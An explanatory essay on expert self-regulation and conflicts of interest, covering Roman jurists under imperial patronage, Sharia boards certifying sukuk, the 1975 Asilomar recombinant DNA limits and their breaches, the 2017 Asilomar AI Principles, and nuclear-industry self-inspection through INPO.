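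Neither Pomponius nor Gaius says that Augustus bound judges, though this theory is coherent. Pomponius says only that Augustus wanted to enhance the law's authority, and Gaius attributes the rule about agreement to Hadrian. The safer conclusion is that imperial backing made an opinion much harder to ignore from the start, and that opinions on which the jurists agreed became formally binding only about a century later. Even then, most opinions may not have been binding. *The Jurist's Mind* describes the jurists' authority as normally "merely persuasive", with the emperor's backing as a special case.

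Modern preferences have also influenced this debate. According to a 2009 review of Kaius Tuori's book *Ancient Roman Lawyers and Modern Legal Ideals*, Tuori argues that scholars projected onto Rome their own belief that law should be independent of politics. Mehmeti, citing Tuori's earlier work, says scholars have tended to imagine either a kind emperor who helped the jurists or a ruthless one who took control of them.

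### Did imperial backing end the jurists' independence?

Labeo, a leading jurist of Augustus's reign, opposed the new regime and turned down the consulship. His rival Capito, also a leading jurist, supported Augustus and became consul. Some scholars think that Labeo continued to give responsa without the emperor's permission. His opposition may have lost him a political career, but he remained influential in law, and later jurists cited him often. Others were more cautious. Mehmeti says that some jurists who disliked the new system stopped giving responsa and concentrated on writing and teaching.

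Rosso Elorriaga argues that jurists with imperial backing remained free to disagree with one another and with the emperor. No source mentions an emperor withdrawing this backing from anyone. Nero exiled the jurist Cassius Longinus for keeping an image of one of Julius Caesar's assassins, not for a legal opinion. Rosso Elorriaga also suggests that jurists of senatorial rank proposed the scheme themselves, because it raised them above competitors from lower classes.

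The lack of recorded punishments is weak evidence, since so few sources survive. Most of the jurists' surviving writing comes from the Digest, where anyone who had lost an emperor's favour would have been less likely to appear. But even this official selection contains a great deal of disagreement, so imperial backing had not made the jurists' opinions uniform. *Greek East and Roman Law* describes the Digest as "a collection of varying opinions on points of law", mostly by jurists who worked in the second and early third centuries.

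Government employment was probably a greater threat to the jurists' independence. Hadrian brought more jurists into his council, and Salvius Julianus, the most famous jurist of the time, governed provinces in Germany, Spain and Africa. According to Mehmeti, every prominent jurist except Pomponius worked for the imperial administration between Hadrian's reign and the Severan emperors, who came to power in 193. Jurists could now influence the emperor's decisions, but their careers depended on him.

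Daalder (2022) argues in *Aequum putavit imperator* that two collections of imperial judgments by the jurist Paul served mainly as propaganda for the emperor Septimius Severus. Yet Paul had not always agreed with the emperor's decisions. Blackhurst mentions one case in which Paul persuaded an emperor and another in which the emperor preferred the advice of Papinian, the most admired jurist of the age. High office was also dangerous. The emperor Caracalla had Papinian killed, and imperial guardsmen later murdered Ulpian, another leading jurist.

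Imperial backing seems to have strengthened the jurists' opinions without immediately ending their independence, because they went on arguing for about two centuries after Augustus. They gradually became dependent as the emperor replaced the public and their peers as their main source of rewards. After about 235, jurists stopped writing major commentaries, and mostly anonymous officials drafted the emperor's laws. War, inflation and political chaos also discouraged legal study in the third century, so imperial control was not the only cause.

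### Counting the votes of dead jurists

Later judges still relied on the books of long-dead jurists, who had often disagreed. In 426 an imperial law, now known as the Law of Citations, gave authority to five of these jurists: Papinian, Paul, Ulpian, Modestinus and Gaius. Judges had to follow the majority view among the five, or Papinian's view if there was no majority.

Suppose a judge must decide whether a buyer has to pay for wine that went sour before he collected it. The votes below are invented.

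| Papinian | Paul | Ulpian | Gaius | Modestinus | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Silent | 3–1 | The buyer pays |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Silent | 2–2 | The buyer doesn't pay, because Papinian breaks the tie |
| Silent | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2–2 | The judge has no casting vote to follow and must choose for himself |

On a yes-or-no question, a tie was possible only if at least one of the five jurists had not given an opinion. Papinian could settle a tie, but three lesser jurists could outvote him however good his reasons were. Judges also had to count the five opinions as independent, although the later jurists could have read the earlier ones and repeated their mistakes. Gaius had an equal vote even though he was not especially well known in his lifetime.

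The legal historian W. W. Buckland, quoted by Blackhurst, considered this "the lowest point" of Roman jurisprudence because the judge counted names instead of weighing arguments. The law gave judges with little legal training a clear answer in most cases, at a time when they could no longer consult living jurists of comparable standing. But it also excluded other jurists whose work deserved authority.

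Justinian effectively abolished the Law of Citations a century later. He told the compilers of the Digest not to judge an opinion by how many authors held it, because one lesser author might be right on a point where many greater ones were wrong. The opinions they selected became law because the emperor had approved the collection.

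## Muftis and the Sharia boards of Islamic banks

Muslim scholars have answered legal questions for centuries and, like the Roman jurists, traditionally did not charge the person who asked. Some now also earn large fees from banks that need their approval for financial products. This makes it possible to compare opinions given with and without a commercial client under the same body of law.

### Fatwas, muftis and judges

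A mufti is a scholar who gives fatwas, which are non-binding opinions on questions of Islamic law, or Sharia. Only a judge, or qadi, can enforce a decision. Skovgaard-Petersen explains in *A Typology of Fatwas* (2015) that judges used to consult muftis on difficult cases and that litigants brought fatwas to court to strengthen their arguments. Fatwas lost this role in most countries when modern states centralised their legal systems, although Saudi courts still accept fatwas from the country's Board of Senior Ulama (religious scholars).

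In the early centuries of Islam a mufti needed no official appointment. *Fatwa as a legal and Religious Tool* (Hameed and Hamid, 2025) says his authority came from his piety, good reputation and skill in legal reasoning. People with questions had to judge these qualities for themselves. The thirteenth-century Syrian jurist al-Nawawi, who wrote a set of rules for muftis, told questioners to find out whether a man was qualified before asking him. They could rely on a widespread reputation for competence, but not on the man's own claim to be learned.

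Al-Nawawi thought a mufti should ideally give his opinions without pay. A mufti could draw a stipend from the public treasury, but he could not charge the person asking. He could accept a gift unless it was a bribe for the answer the giver wanted. Al-Nawawi also recorded a way around the ban on fees: the mufti could give the spoken answer free and charge for writing it down. Skovgaard-Petersen describes the advice as "nominally" free, which suggests that practice sometimes differed from the ideal.

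Even when muftis give advice for free, people still ask several until one gives the answer they want. Muslims call this "fatwa-shopping", and searchable online archives have made it easier. The archives also let careful readers compare the muftis' arguments.

### Indonesia and Türkiye

Many muftis now work for institutions. *Competing Models of Fatwa Authority* (Iskandar and Sofuoğlu, 2026) compares Indonesia's main fatwa council, the Majelis Ulama Indonesia (MUI), with Türkiye's Presidency of Religious Affairs (Diyanet), a state institution founded in 1924. Neither body's fatwas are legally binding, and Diyanet says that its own create no enforceable duty.

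MUI competes with two other Indonesian organisations, Nahdlatul Ulama and Muhammadiyah, which sometimes reach different conclusions on the same issue. MUI still influences legislation and government policy, according to Skovgaard-Petersen. It also rules on which products are halal (permissible), so food companies have a commercial reason to follow its opinions. Hameed and Hamid call it semi-official and report complaints that its decision-making is not transparent enough.

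Diyanet gives one official answer through local mufti offices, websites and telephone hotlines. This avoids the confusion of competing fatwas, but the government that runs Diyanet may influence what it says. States have often wanted muftis to supply religious arguments for policies such as family planning. Iskandar and Sofuoğlu studied documents rather than behaviour, so their comparison can't show whether Indonesians or Turks follow official fatwas more closely.

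### Why a certificate sells

Islamic banks must not charge interest, and customers who care about this can't easily check a complicated contract themselves. Each bank therefore appoints a Sharia board of scholars who certify that its products are permissible. Customers trust the certificate largely because they trust the people who signed it. GlobalCapital's *Scholars in demand* quotes a warning that a product sold in the Gulf is likely to fail if the three scholars who certified it all come from the Far East, because Muslims tend to prefer fatwas from scholars they know.

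Investors also seem to value scholars' reputations. Zawya's *The ingredients for a successful sukuk* describes a study which found that companies' share prices reacted better to their Islamic bond issues when the certifying scholars had strong reputations. The number of scholars made no significant difference.

Better evidence that investors follow scholars comes from Saudi Arabia, where two scholars regularly tell the public whether it is permissible to buy shares in companies about to list. They address investors, not the company selling the shares. *The Impact of Shari'a Compliance Advices (SCAs) on the Saudi Capital Market* (Al-Mansour, 2018) examined 76 share offers between 2005 and 2017. Both scholars approved 26 of them and both rejected 34. Only the more lenient scholar approved the other 16, because he tolerates a small amount of interest-based finance in a company whose main business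 is permissible.

Offers that both scholars rejected attracted about 56% fewer individual subscribers than those both approved, after adjusting for factors such as the size of the offer and the number of banks taking applications. Al-Mansour misreads a coefficient of −0.81 on a logarithmic scale and reports the difference as 80%. Twenty-nine of the 34 rejected companies were insurers, and only three insurers won approval, so it is hard to separate the scholars' influence from the unpopularity of insurance shares. However, Al-Mansour's adjustment for the insurance sector barely changed the result.

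When only the stricter scholar objected, the number of subscribers did not fall significantly. Investors apparently needed just one respected scholar to approve. If bank customers behave the same way, a bank can win their trust by hiring a lenient scholar, even if stricter ones disagree.

The Saudi scholars also have ties to banks. Both approved Bank Albilad's 2005 share offer and have sat on its Sharia board, though they may have joined the board after the offer.

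### What a scholar stands to lose

A scholar who refuses to certify a bank's product may lose the fee, the seat on that bank's board and invitations from other banks. Nobody has to publish these payments, so estimates vary widely. McBain's *Dollars for Scholars* reports one estimate of $2,000 a day for the most sought-after scholars and another of $1,000 to $1,500 an hour, plus an annual bonus of $10,000 to $20,000 for each seat. Funds@Work, a consultancy that studies the scholars' networks, says a seat can pay more than $200,000 a year and a large transaction can bring in millions.

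A few scholars hold many of the seats on Sharia boards. Funds@Work found that the top ten held 450 seats, or 40% of the total. *Top Shariah scholars in GCC* (Singh, 2009) reports that the top ten in the Gulf alone had 253 seats at the end of 2008. *Adding Social Responsibility and Accountability to the Mandate of SAB* (Khorshid, 2019) mentions one scholar with 77. If he worked 250 days a year and did nothing else, he could give each board about three days a year.

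Holding many seats could make a scholar more independent, since he relies less on any one client, but it also gives him more to lose if other banks hear that he is difficult. Overlapping boards also make it less likely that anyone will catch a mistake. McBain reports that scholars avoid criticising one another in public, partly because the board they criticise would often include one of the leading scholars. A chairman usually picks the other members of his board, and the two busiest scholars sat together on about half of their boards.

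Boards rarely keep or share minutes, so a scholar could approve products for money without losing the reputation that banks pay for. In 2011 Goldman Sachs listed eight scholars as endorsers of its planned Islamic bonds in a draft prospectus. At least three reportedly said they had never seen the document.

### The objection to most Islamic bonds

Sukuk, or Islamic bonds, were the most prominent product that these boards certified. A sukuk gives investors a share in assets and the income they produce, whereas a conventional bond is a loan that pays interest. The modern market grew out of another piece of non-binding advice, a 1988 decision by the Islamic Jurisprudence Council that certificates representing mostly tangible assets could be traded. The Dubai International Financial Centre (2015) credits the council's standing with enabling trading in Malaysia from 1995.

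Many sukuk were partnerships between investors and the company raising the money. *Purchase Undertakings in Recent Sukuk Issuances* (Motani and Coats, 2019) explains that investors typically received a preset amount, often linked to an interest rate, and that the company promised to buy back the investors' share.

Suppose investors put $100 million into such a partnership when the market interest rate is 5%. If the project earns $15 million in a year, they receive $5 million and the company keeps the rest as an "incentive" for good management. If it earns only $3 million, the company lends them the missing $2 million and recovers it later. When the sukuk matures, the company buys their share for $100 million, whether it is worth $70 million or $130 million. The investors have earned 5% a year and got their money back, as lenders would.

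Muhammad Taqi Usmani, a retired judge of Pakistan's Supreme Court, objected to all three devices in *Sukuk and their Contemporary Applications*, a paper later republished by IslamiCity. He chaired the Sharia board of AAOIFI, a Bahrain-based body that writes accounting and Sharia standards for Islamic finance. He argued that under Islamic law, investors earn a profit because they accept the risk of a loss. A partner who guarantees another partner's capital removes that risk, so a promise to buy at face value is unlawful, whereas a promise to buy at market value is acceptable because it guarantees nothing. He also considered the loan unlawful. He found the incentive objectionable but not unlawful, noting that a manager who let returns fall from 15% to 10% would still receive a bonus.

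Some scholars replied that the ban on guarantees covers business partnerships but not simple co-ownership of property, and that sukuk holders are only co-owners. Usmani answered that people who buy an asset together to earn money from it are business partners. The industry's practical argument was that credit rating agencies wouldn't give sukuk good ratings without a guarantee. Usmani thought Islamic banks should support a rating agency of their own.

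AAOIFI's published standards already prohibited a partner from promising to buy at face value, yet Sharia boards had continued to approve such promises. Usmani accepted that the boards had reason to be lenient when Islamic banks were few and weak, but believed that time had passed. The Washington Times (2008) reported that many people in the industry said scholars had known about the bonds' structural problems.

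### Usmani's 85% and the 2008 resolution

In November 2007 Usmani told Reuters that about 85% of sukuk broke Islamic law because of repurchase promises. That figure may be too high, because he accepted such promises in sukuk based on leases, and the rating agency Standard & Poor's put partnerships at only about 60% of the sukuk issued in 2007, according to Gulf News' *Sukuk should be equity instruments*. His paper criticises "virtually all" sukuk for guaranteeing investors' capital but gives no percentage.

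AAOIFI's scholars had recently discussed the subject without reaching a conclusion. One of them, Mohamed Elgari, later wrote that "then came the storm", as *Scholars debate Taqi's paper on sukuk* (2008) reports, and he complained that reporters love numbers. The scholars met again in Bahrain on 13 and 14 February 2008 and issued a resolution, which Parker (2008), in *AAOIFI Proposals Spark Fresh Sukuk Debate*, sets out. It said that:

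- investors in tradable sukuk must really own the underlying assets
- these sukuk must not represent debts or streams of revenue, with limited exceptions
- managers must not promise loans to cover low profits, but may build up a reserve
- managers, partners and agents must not promise to buy the assets at face value
- a company that leases the assets may promise to buy them at face value, unless it is also the investors' partner, manager or agent
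- Sharia boards must check the contracts and how companies carry them out, as well as the initial design.

Parker notes the irony that some of AAOIFI's scholars had approved earlier sukuk. Funds@Work later found that the 17 scholars linked to AAOIFI held about half of all Sharia board seats, so the people who set the standard were largely the same people who had departed from it. The scholars ruled against a structure their clients used, which suggests that fees had not bought their agreement. But they also treated existing sukuk as valid, so they did not have to disown certificates they had approved.

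The dispute also gives a rare indication of what happens to a scholar who dissents. *Controversy and Islamic Banking* (2008), a column in Asharq Al-Awsat, mentions a press report that prominent figures in Islamic banking had called Usmani a conspirator against sukuk. He still held eight board seats in the Gulf at the end of 2008. As one of the field's most eminent scholars, he could probably survive a quarrel with the industry more easily than a junior colleague could.

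### Did the ruling cause the fall in sales?

Sukuk sales fell 57% in 2008, from $34.3 billion to $14.9 billion, according to Standard & Poor's totals published by FinanceAsia. Other estimates of the fall range from 44% to 68%. AAOIFI's secretary-general, Mohamad Nedal Alchaar, blamed the organisation's chairman, Usmani, saying in Arabian Business' *Islamic bond market wrecked by critical remarks* that his statements had "wrecked the market".

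But the global financial crisis had also made borrowing harder. Figures in MEED's *Islamic bonds market stages slow recovery* (2009) let us compare the average pace of sales before and after the crisis worsened in autumn 2008.

| Period | Sukuk issued, $ billion | Average per month, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 26.6 | 2.2 |
| January–July 2008 | 11.1 | 1.6 |
| August–December 2008 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
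| January–July 2009 | 9.3 | 1.3 |

The monthly pace was 28% lower in the first seven months of 2008 than in 2007. Usmani's remarks and the resolution could explain some of this, but credit was already tight. The pace then halved as the crisis deepened, several months after the resolution, so the ruling is a less likely cause of that second drop. However, a few large deals can move these averages, and MEED's *The evolution of Islamic bonds* (2008) had already reported a 50% fall by 14 September, the day before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

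Most analysts blamed the financial crisis for the fall in sukuk sales. The rating agency Moody's estimated that without it, 2008 sales would have been almost three times as high, according to IFR's *Sukuk hopes remain high*. That would have brought them close to Moody's 2007 total of $47 billion, so the ruling would account for little of the fall. Ali and Mufti (2008), in *Sukuk*, also blamed the credit crunch, but they were lawyers who worked on such deals and had an interest in playing down religious doubts.

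A comparison with similar products that AAOIFI hadn't criticised would help show whether its criticism reduced sukuk sales. VoxEU's *Quo vadis Islamic finance* reports that sales of structured finance, such as bonds backed by mortgages, fell by about 80% in 2008, more than sales of sukuk did. But the financial crisis began with those products, so their sales would probably have fallen further anyway.

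Lease-based sukuk are a closer match, because the resolution still allowed face-value promises in most of them. Leases made up more than 45% of the sukuk issued in 2008, compared with at most 40% in 2007 if partnerships made up 60% that year. Based on these shares and Standard & Poor's totals, partnership sukuk fell by at least 60% and leases by at most 51%. Standard & Poor's thought the debate among scholars was the most likely reason leases were popular, according to Emirates 24/7's *Sukuk outlook is still good*. Leases are also easier to understand, which may have appealed to nervous investors during the crisis. The ruling therefore probably had more effect on the kind of sukuk companies issued than on the total amount.

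It did not settle the legal argument. The State Bank of Pakistan, the central bank of Usmani's own country, said in a note to its version of a sukuk standard that the ban on face-value promises did not apply to co-ownership. Usmani had rejected that distinction in his paper.

### Seat limits and central boards

Malaysia has gone furthest in trying to reduce banks' influence over their scholars. It created a national Sharia board that can make binding decisions, so a bank's own scholars no longer make the final decision. McBain credits Malaysia with pioneering most of the other proposed remedies too, which include limits on the number of boards a scholar can join and the appointment of other experts. Since January 2011, its central bank has also applied a governance framework that makes directors and managers, as well as scholars, responsible for Sharia compliance (Shamsher and Zulkarnain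 2016). Parker reported in 2008 that Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates were adopting central boards as well.

Limiting how many board seats each scholar may hold would not necessarily leave banks short of scholars. *Islamic Finance Industry, Where To* cites a 2010 count of 621 scholars holding 1,767 seats, an average of fewer than three each, so even with a limit of three, those scholars could in theory fill every seat. But banks would lose the famous scholars who attract customers, and many of the lesser-known ones may lack financial training.

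Neither remedy ends the conflict of interest, because a bank would still choose and pay its own board. A central board gives a scholar some protection, since he can tell a client that the regulator would overrule him. But it could also give the government more influence over religious opinions, as critics of Diyanet fear in Türkiye.

There is little evidence on whether these reforms work. *The impact of proximity within elite corporate networks* found no change between 2011 and 2015 in how much the Sharia boards of 140 institutions in 16 countries overlapped. Institutions performed best when their scholars were moderately connected to those on other boards, perhaps because shared members spread useful information. The study did not measure whether scholars gave more honest opinions.

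## The 1975 Asilomar conference and limits on genetic research

The biologists who called for limits on genetic research in 1974 acted about a year after the experiments that alarmed them, whereas Usmani criticised sukuk after banks had been selling them for years. Some of the biologists were restricting their own work.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply.

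Most of this work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or genes from cancer-causing viruses. They had not shown that this would happen, but they could not rule it out.

### From a pause to graded containment

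Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already given up a planned experiment that would have joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into bacteria. According to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a federal bioethics commission, he did so after another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to dissuade him.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a practical method using plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Other laboratories asked for supplies. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked to learn that some of them planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had abandoned.

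The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 its eleven members, including Baltimore, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before inserting other animal DNA. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

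About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precautions, each adding to the one before.

| Risk | Main laboratory precautions | Bacteria and plasmids |
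|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Existing ones |
| Low | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets | Existing ones until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Weakened, so that they multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
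| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested to confirm that their growth can be confined to the laboratory |

Suppose a scientist wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA in *E. coli*. The pieces might contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so the statement required a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened strain of bacteria. Such strains were still being developed, so for this experiment the new rules were stricter in practice than the pause, during which scientists had only been asked to think carefully.

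The conference also kept some experiments off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

### Why the pause held

Cook-Deegan knows of no breach of the pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* goes further and says that all scientists observed it, even though many had protested. But nobody inspected laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed if the scientist kept quiet.

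Most scientists wanted credit for their discoveries and had to publish to get it, so they had little reason to run a forbidden experiment in secret. A journal's reviewers or a funder reading a progress report could have recognised such an experiment. The field was also small, and laboratories asked one another for plasmids, so its leaders could learn who was planning what.

The signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to gain from continuing the research, and James Watson, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the structure of DNA. Their names made the warning hard to dismiss, and because they also held back, other scientists could pause without falling behind them.

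The pause was also easy to accept because it lasted seven months and left scientists free to do many other experiments. Cook-Deegan compares it to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, which is much easier than accepting a permanent speed limit. In terms of the earlier condition, *p* (the chance of detection) was high and *c* (the burden of compliance) was low.

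### Esteem, legislation and money

Scientists probably kept to the pause in 1974 mostly because they wanted their colleagues' respect and sincerely feared the hazard. NIH had not yet issued rules for this research, and a scientist who ignored the letter risked the anger of colleagues but no formal penalty. Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist, called the dangers "imaginary" but, as far as anyone knows, still kept to the pause, which suggests that fear of the hazard wasn't essential.

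Scientists were also already worried about regulation. Berg later wrote that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", a remark quoted in *Trust in Science*. The threat became much more concrete after the conference. By March 1977 members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years, but none became law.

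Federal funding began to back the limits after the pause and before the bills. As the conference ended, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the draft Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded research, and in June 1976 NIH issued detailed guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* points out that NIH was the main funder of the research. A university that ignored the guidelines therefore risked losing its grants. Even a suspected violation could interrupt funding. NIH suspended Thomas's recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated missing paperwork, although it concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules.

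Privately funded laboratories help separate these influences, because NIH had no grants to withhold from them. Many followed the guidelines anyway. Their scientists may have cared what university colleagues thought, but companies also had a commercial motive. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology around Boston, finds that companies and their investors welcomed local regulation because it made their business more predictable, while academics resented it.

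### The 1977 breach in San Francisco

The race among laboratories to copy the first mammalian genes tested the guidelines more severely. At the University of California, San Francisco, Axel Ullrich was competing with Walter Gilbert's Harvard team to copy the rat insulin gene. The best tool was a new plasmid, pBR322. NIH's advisory committee approved it provisionally in January 1977, but scientists could not use it until the NIH director certified it. Ullrich, who had been in the United States for only six months, heard by telephone that it had been approved and began work.

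His laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February but continued the experiments until at least 3 March. The head of his department, William Rutter, then spoke informally to NIH's deputy director, and they decided against a formal report. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The team announced in May that it had copied the gene using a different, certified plasmid, and did not mention the earlier work.

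*Science* revealed the breach in September, and the Senate held hearings in November. NIH and the university investigated and took no further action.

The matter came up again in a patent dispute with the drug company Eli Lilly. In 1995 a federal judge found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February and had presented data from the forbidden experiments as if they came from the certified plasmid. Rutter's colleague Howard Goodman had been negotiating with the biotechnology company Genentech at the time, and his notes of a call in March 1977 read, "Lay low. Not approved." The judge, who also relied heavily on expert evidence from Gilbert, the university's former rival, ruled the university's insulin patent unenforceable. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 1997 but held the disputed claims invalid for an unrelated reason.

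The breach put nobody in danger, since tests soon showed that pBR322 was among the safest plasmids available, and NIH certified it that July. But it exposed a weakness in enforcement, because NIH's deputy director knew within weeks, yet the public learned of it from a journalist. Cook-Deegan thinks that earlier publicity might have led Congress to pass a stricter law. If so, the threat of legislation that gave scientists a reason to obey the guidelines also gave them and NIH a reason to keep a breach quiet.

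Funders could punish researchers when they chose to. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. His main offence was breaking the rules that protect patients, which may explain the much harsher response.

### What the scientists left out

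The participants at Asilomar wrote rules for themselves. *Scientific slop*, a critique of self-governance in genomics, argues that molecular biologists dominated the meeting to preserve their freedom, and that ethicists and the public had little part in it. It adds that scientists abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade as competition increased.

*Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* gives a more favourable explanation, that NIH relaxed the rules because scientists understood the risks better. The conference had recommended that precautions start strict and change with the evidence, and the feared hazards have not proved substantial. Competition may have sped up the relaxation, but the basic system survived. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* says that the biosafety protocols agreed at Asilomar are still in force in the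 United States.

The public later gained some influence. NIH added non-scientists to its advisory committee. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, halted recombinant DNA research there until a citizens' committee had examined it. The council lifted the ban in early 1977. By then, however, scientists had defined the problem as one of laboratory safety.

That definition left out deliberate misuse. Cobb (2025) argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, would have brought an understanding of that threat if he had attended. One reply is that governments were handling weapons separately. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after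 the conference. But the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme despite joining the convention.

The conference warned of serious problems from large-scale use in industry but said little about the scientists' own financial interests. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. The events in San Francisco suggest that such interests deserved more attention.

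Some members of the public wanted a broader discussion. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a letter that Kenneth Quade, a Wisconsin citizen, sent to Berg shortly before the conference. Quade cited scientists' warnings that the public should discuss the moral and political implications of genetic engineering. Scientists could agree on laboratory precautions, such as gloves and air pressure, far more easily than on whether anyone should alter human heredity.

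### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made that question urgent. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired an international summit in Washington that December. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that doing so was appropriate.

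On 25 November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells, because the girls' father carried the virus. Experts replied that doctors could already prevent fathers from infecting their children without editing genes, as *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* reports. More than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars quickly condemned the experiment.

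Their disapproval came too late to prevent the births. According to the official Chinese investigation, quoted in *Making sense of it all*, He organised a secret team, evaded supervision and forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. He had healthy people take blood tests in place of participants with HIV, whom Chinese rules barred from fertility treatment.

He announced the births himself, so secrecy doesn't fully explain why concern for esteem failed to deter him. He evidently expected the glory of being first to outweigh the criticism. He may also have had some encouragement, though *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* says it remains unclear how much support he received from scientists who were in contact with him. Long before He's experiment, Cook-Deegan had warned that research moratoria generally work but that isolated individuals may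 violate them. A single violation in 1974 would probably have done no harm, but the one in 2018 changed the genes of children who had no say.

The Chinese health ministry's guidelines on fertility treatment already prohibited gene editing, but *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* explains that such guidelines are harder to enforce than legislation. Prosecutors therefore relied on a more general crime, practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. His colleagues Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, named in *Human genome editing*, received lighter sentences. China then amended its criminal code, effective March 2021, to punish implanting a gene-edited human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

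### The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

To recall the 1975 conference, the Future of Life Institute chose the same conference centre for the meeting that produced its 23 AI principles. It also borrowed the method of having experts agree on limits before governments acted, and kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Many prominent researchers signed the list, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

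One of the AI principles, that efforts to reduce risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact", closely resembles the central idea of the 1975 statement. But Berg and colleagues also specified the precautions each type of experiment needed, so a visitor could have checked whether a laboratory had the right equipment. The AI principles call for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that improve themselves, but don't name any. Developers' later safety frameworks are more specific, although each company chooses its own thresholds.

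Breaches are also harder to detect in AI. A biologist in 1974 depended on colleagues for plasmids and on journals for recognition, but an AI company can train a model on its own computers, publish nothing about its methods and still profit.

No funder had the influence over AI developers that NIH had over genetic researchers. The Future of Life Institute gave grants to academic researchers, but the leading developers relied on investors and their own revenue. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 in a resolution that imposed no duties. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) doubted that the Asilomar model could be repeated for newer controversies, partly because of the economic interests involved. Those interests were already strong in AI in 2017, and many researchers who signed the principles worked for the companies that would have to follow them.

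## Self-regulation in nuclear power and the chemical industry

American nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers acted only after disasters, whereas the biologists at Asilomar agreed limits before their experiments had hurt anyone. In March 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main American chemical trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care.

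Companies in each industry shared a reputation, so an accident at one harmed them all. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that people who lived far from a chemical plant didn't distinguish one company from another. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that the public and government distrusted.

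Companies that share a reputation have a reason to care about each other's safety, but each may still not have enough reason to pay for its own precautions. Suppose an accident at any one of 50 equal companies would cost the industry $5 billion in lost trust. A precaution that lowers one company's chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $50 million to the industry, but only $1 million of that goes to the company. If the precaution costs $10 million, no company will take it alone, although all 50 would gain if everyone did.

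### How INPO inspects and rates plants

An INPO team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, compares what it sees with INPO's performance objectives, and writes up each weakness with a recommendation. It then presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO gives the plant an overall rating, currently from 1 (best) to 4, and checks more often on plants that do badly. The electrical workers' union IBEW reports that one Arkansas plant improved from 3 to 1 in two years.

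INPO also monitors plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place describes how INPO collects data on equipment, power output and incidents, which utilities can use to compare their plants with the rest of the industry.

Chief executives must attend a meeting where they discuss the plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who then chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant and knew less about two of its coal-fired units. An executive who might ignore a stranger's criticism has to face people who run the same kind of plant and would also be harmed by an accident at his.

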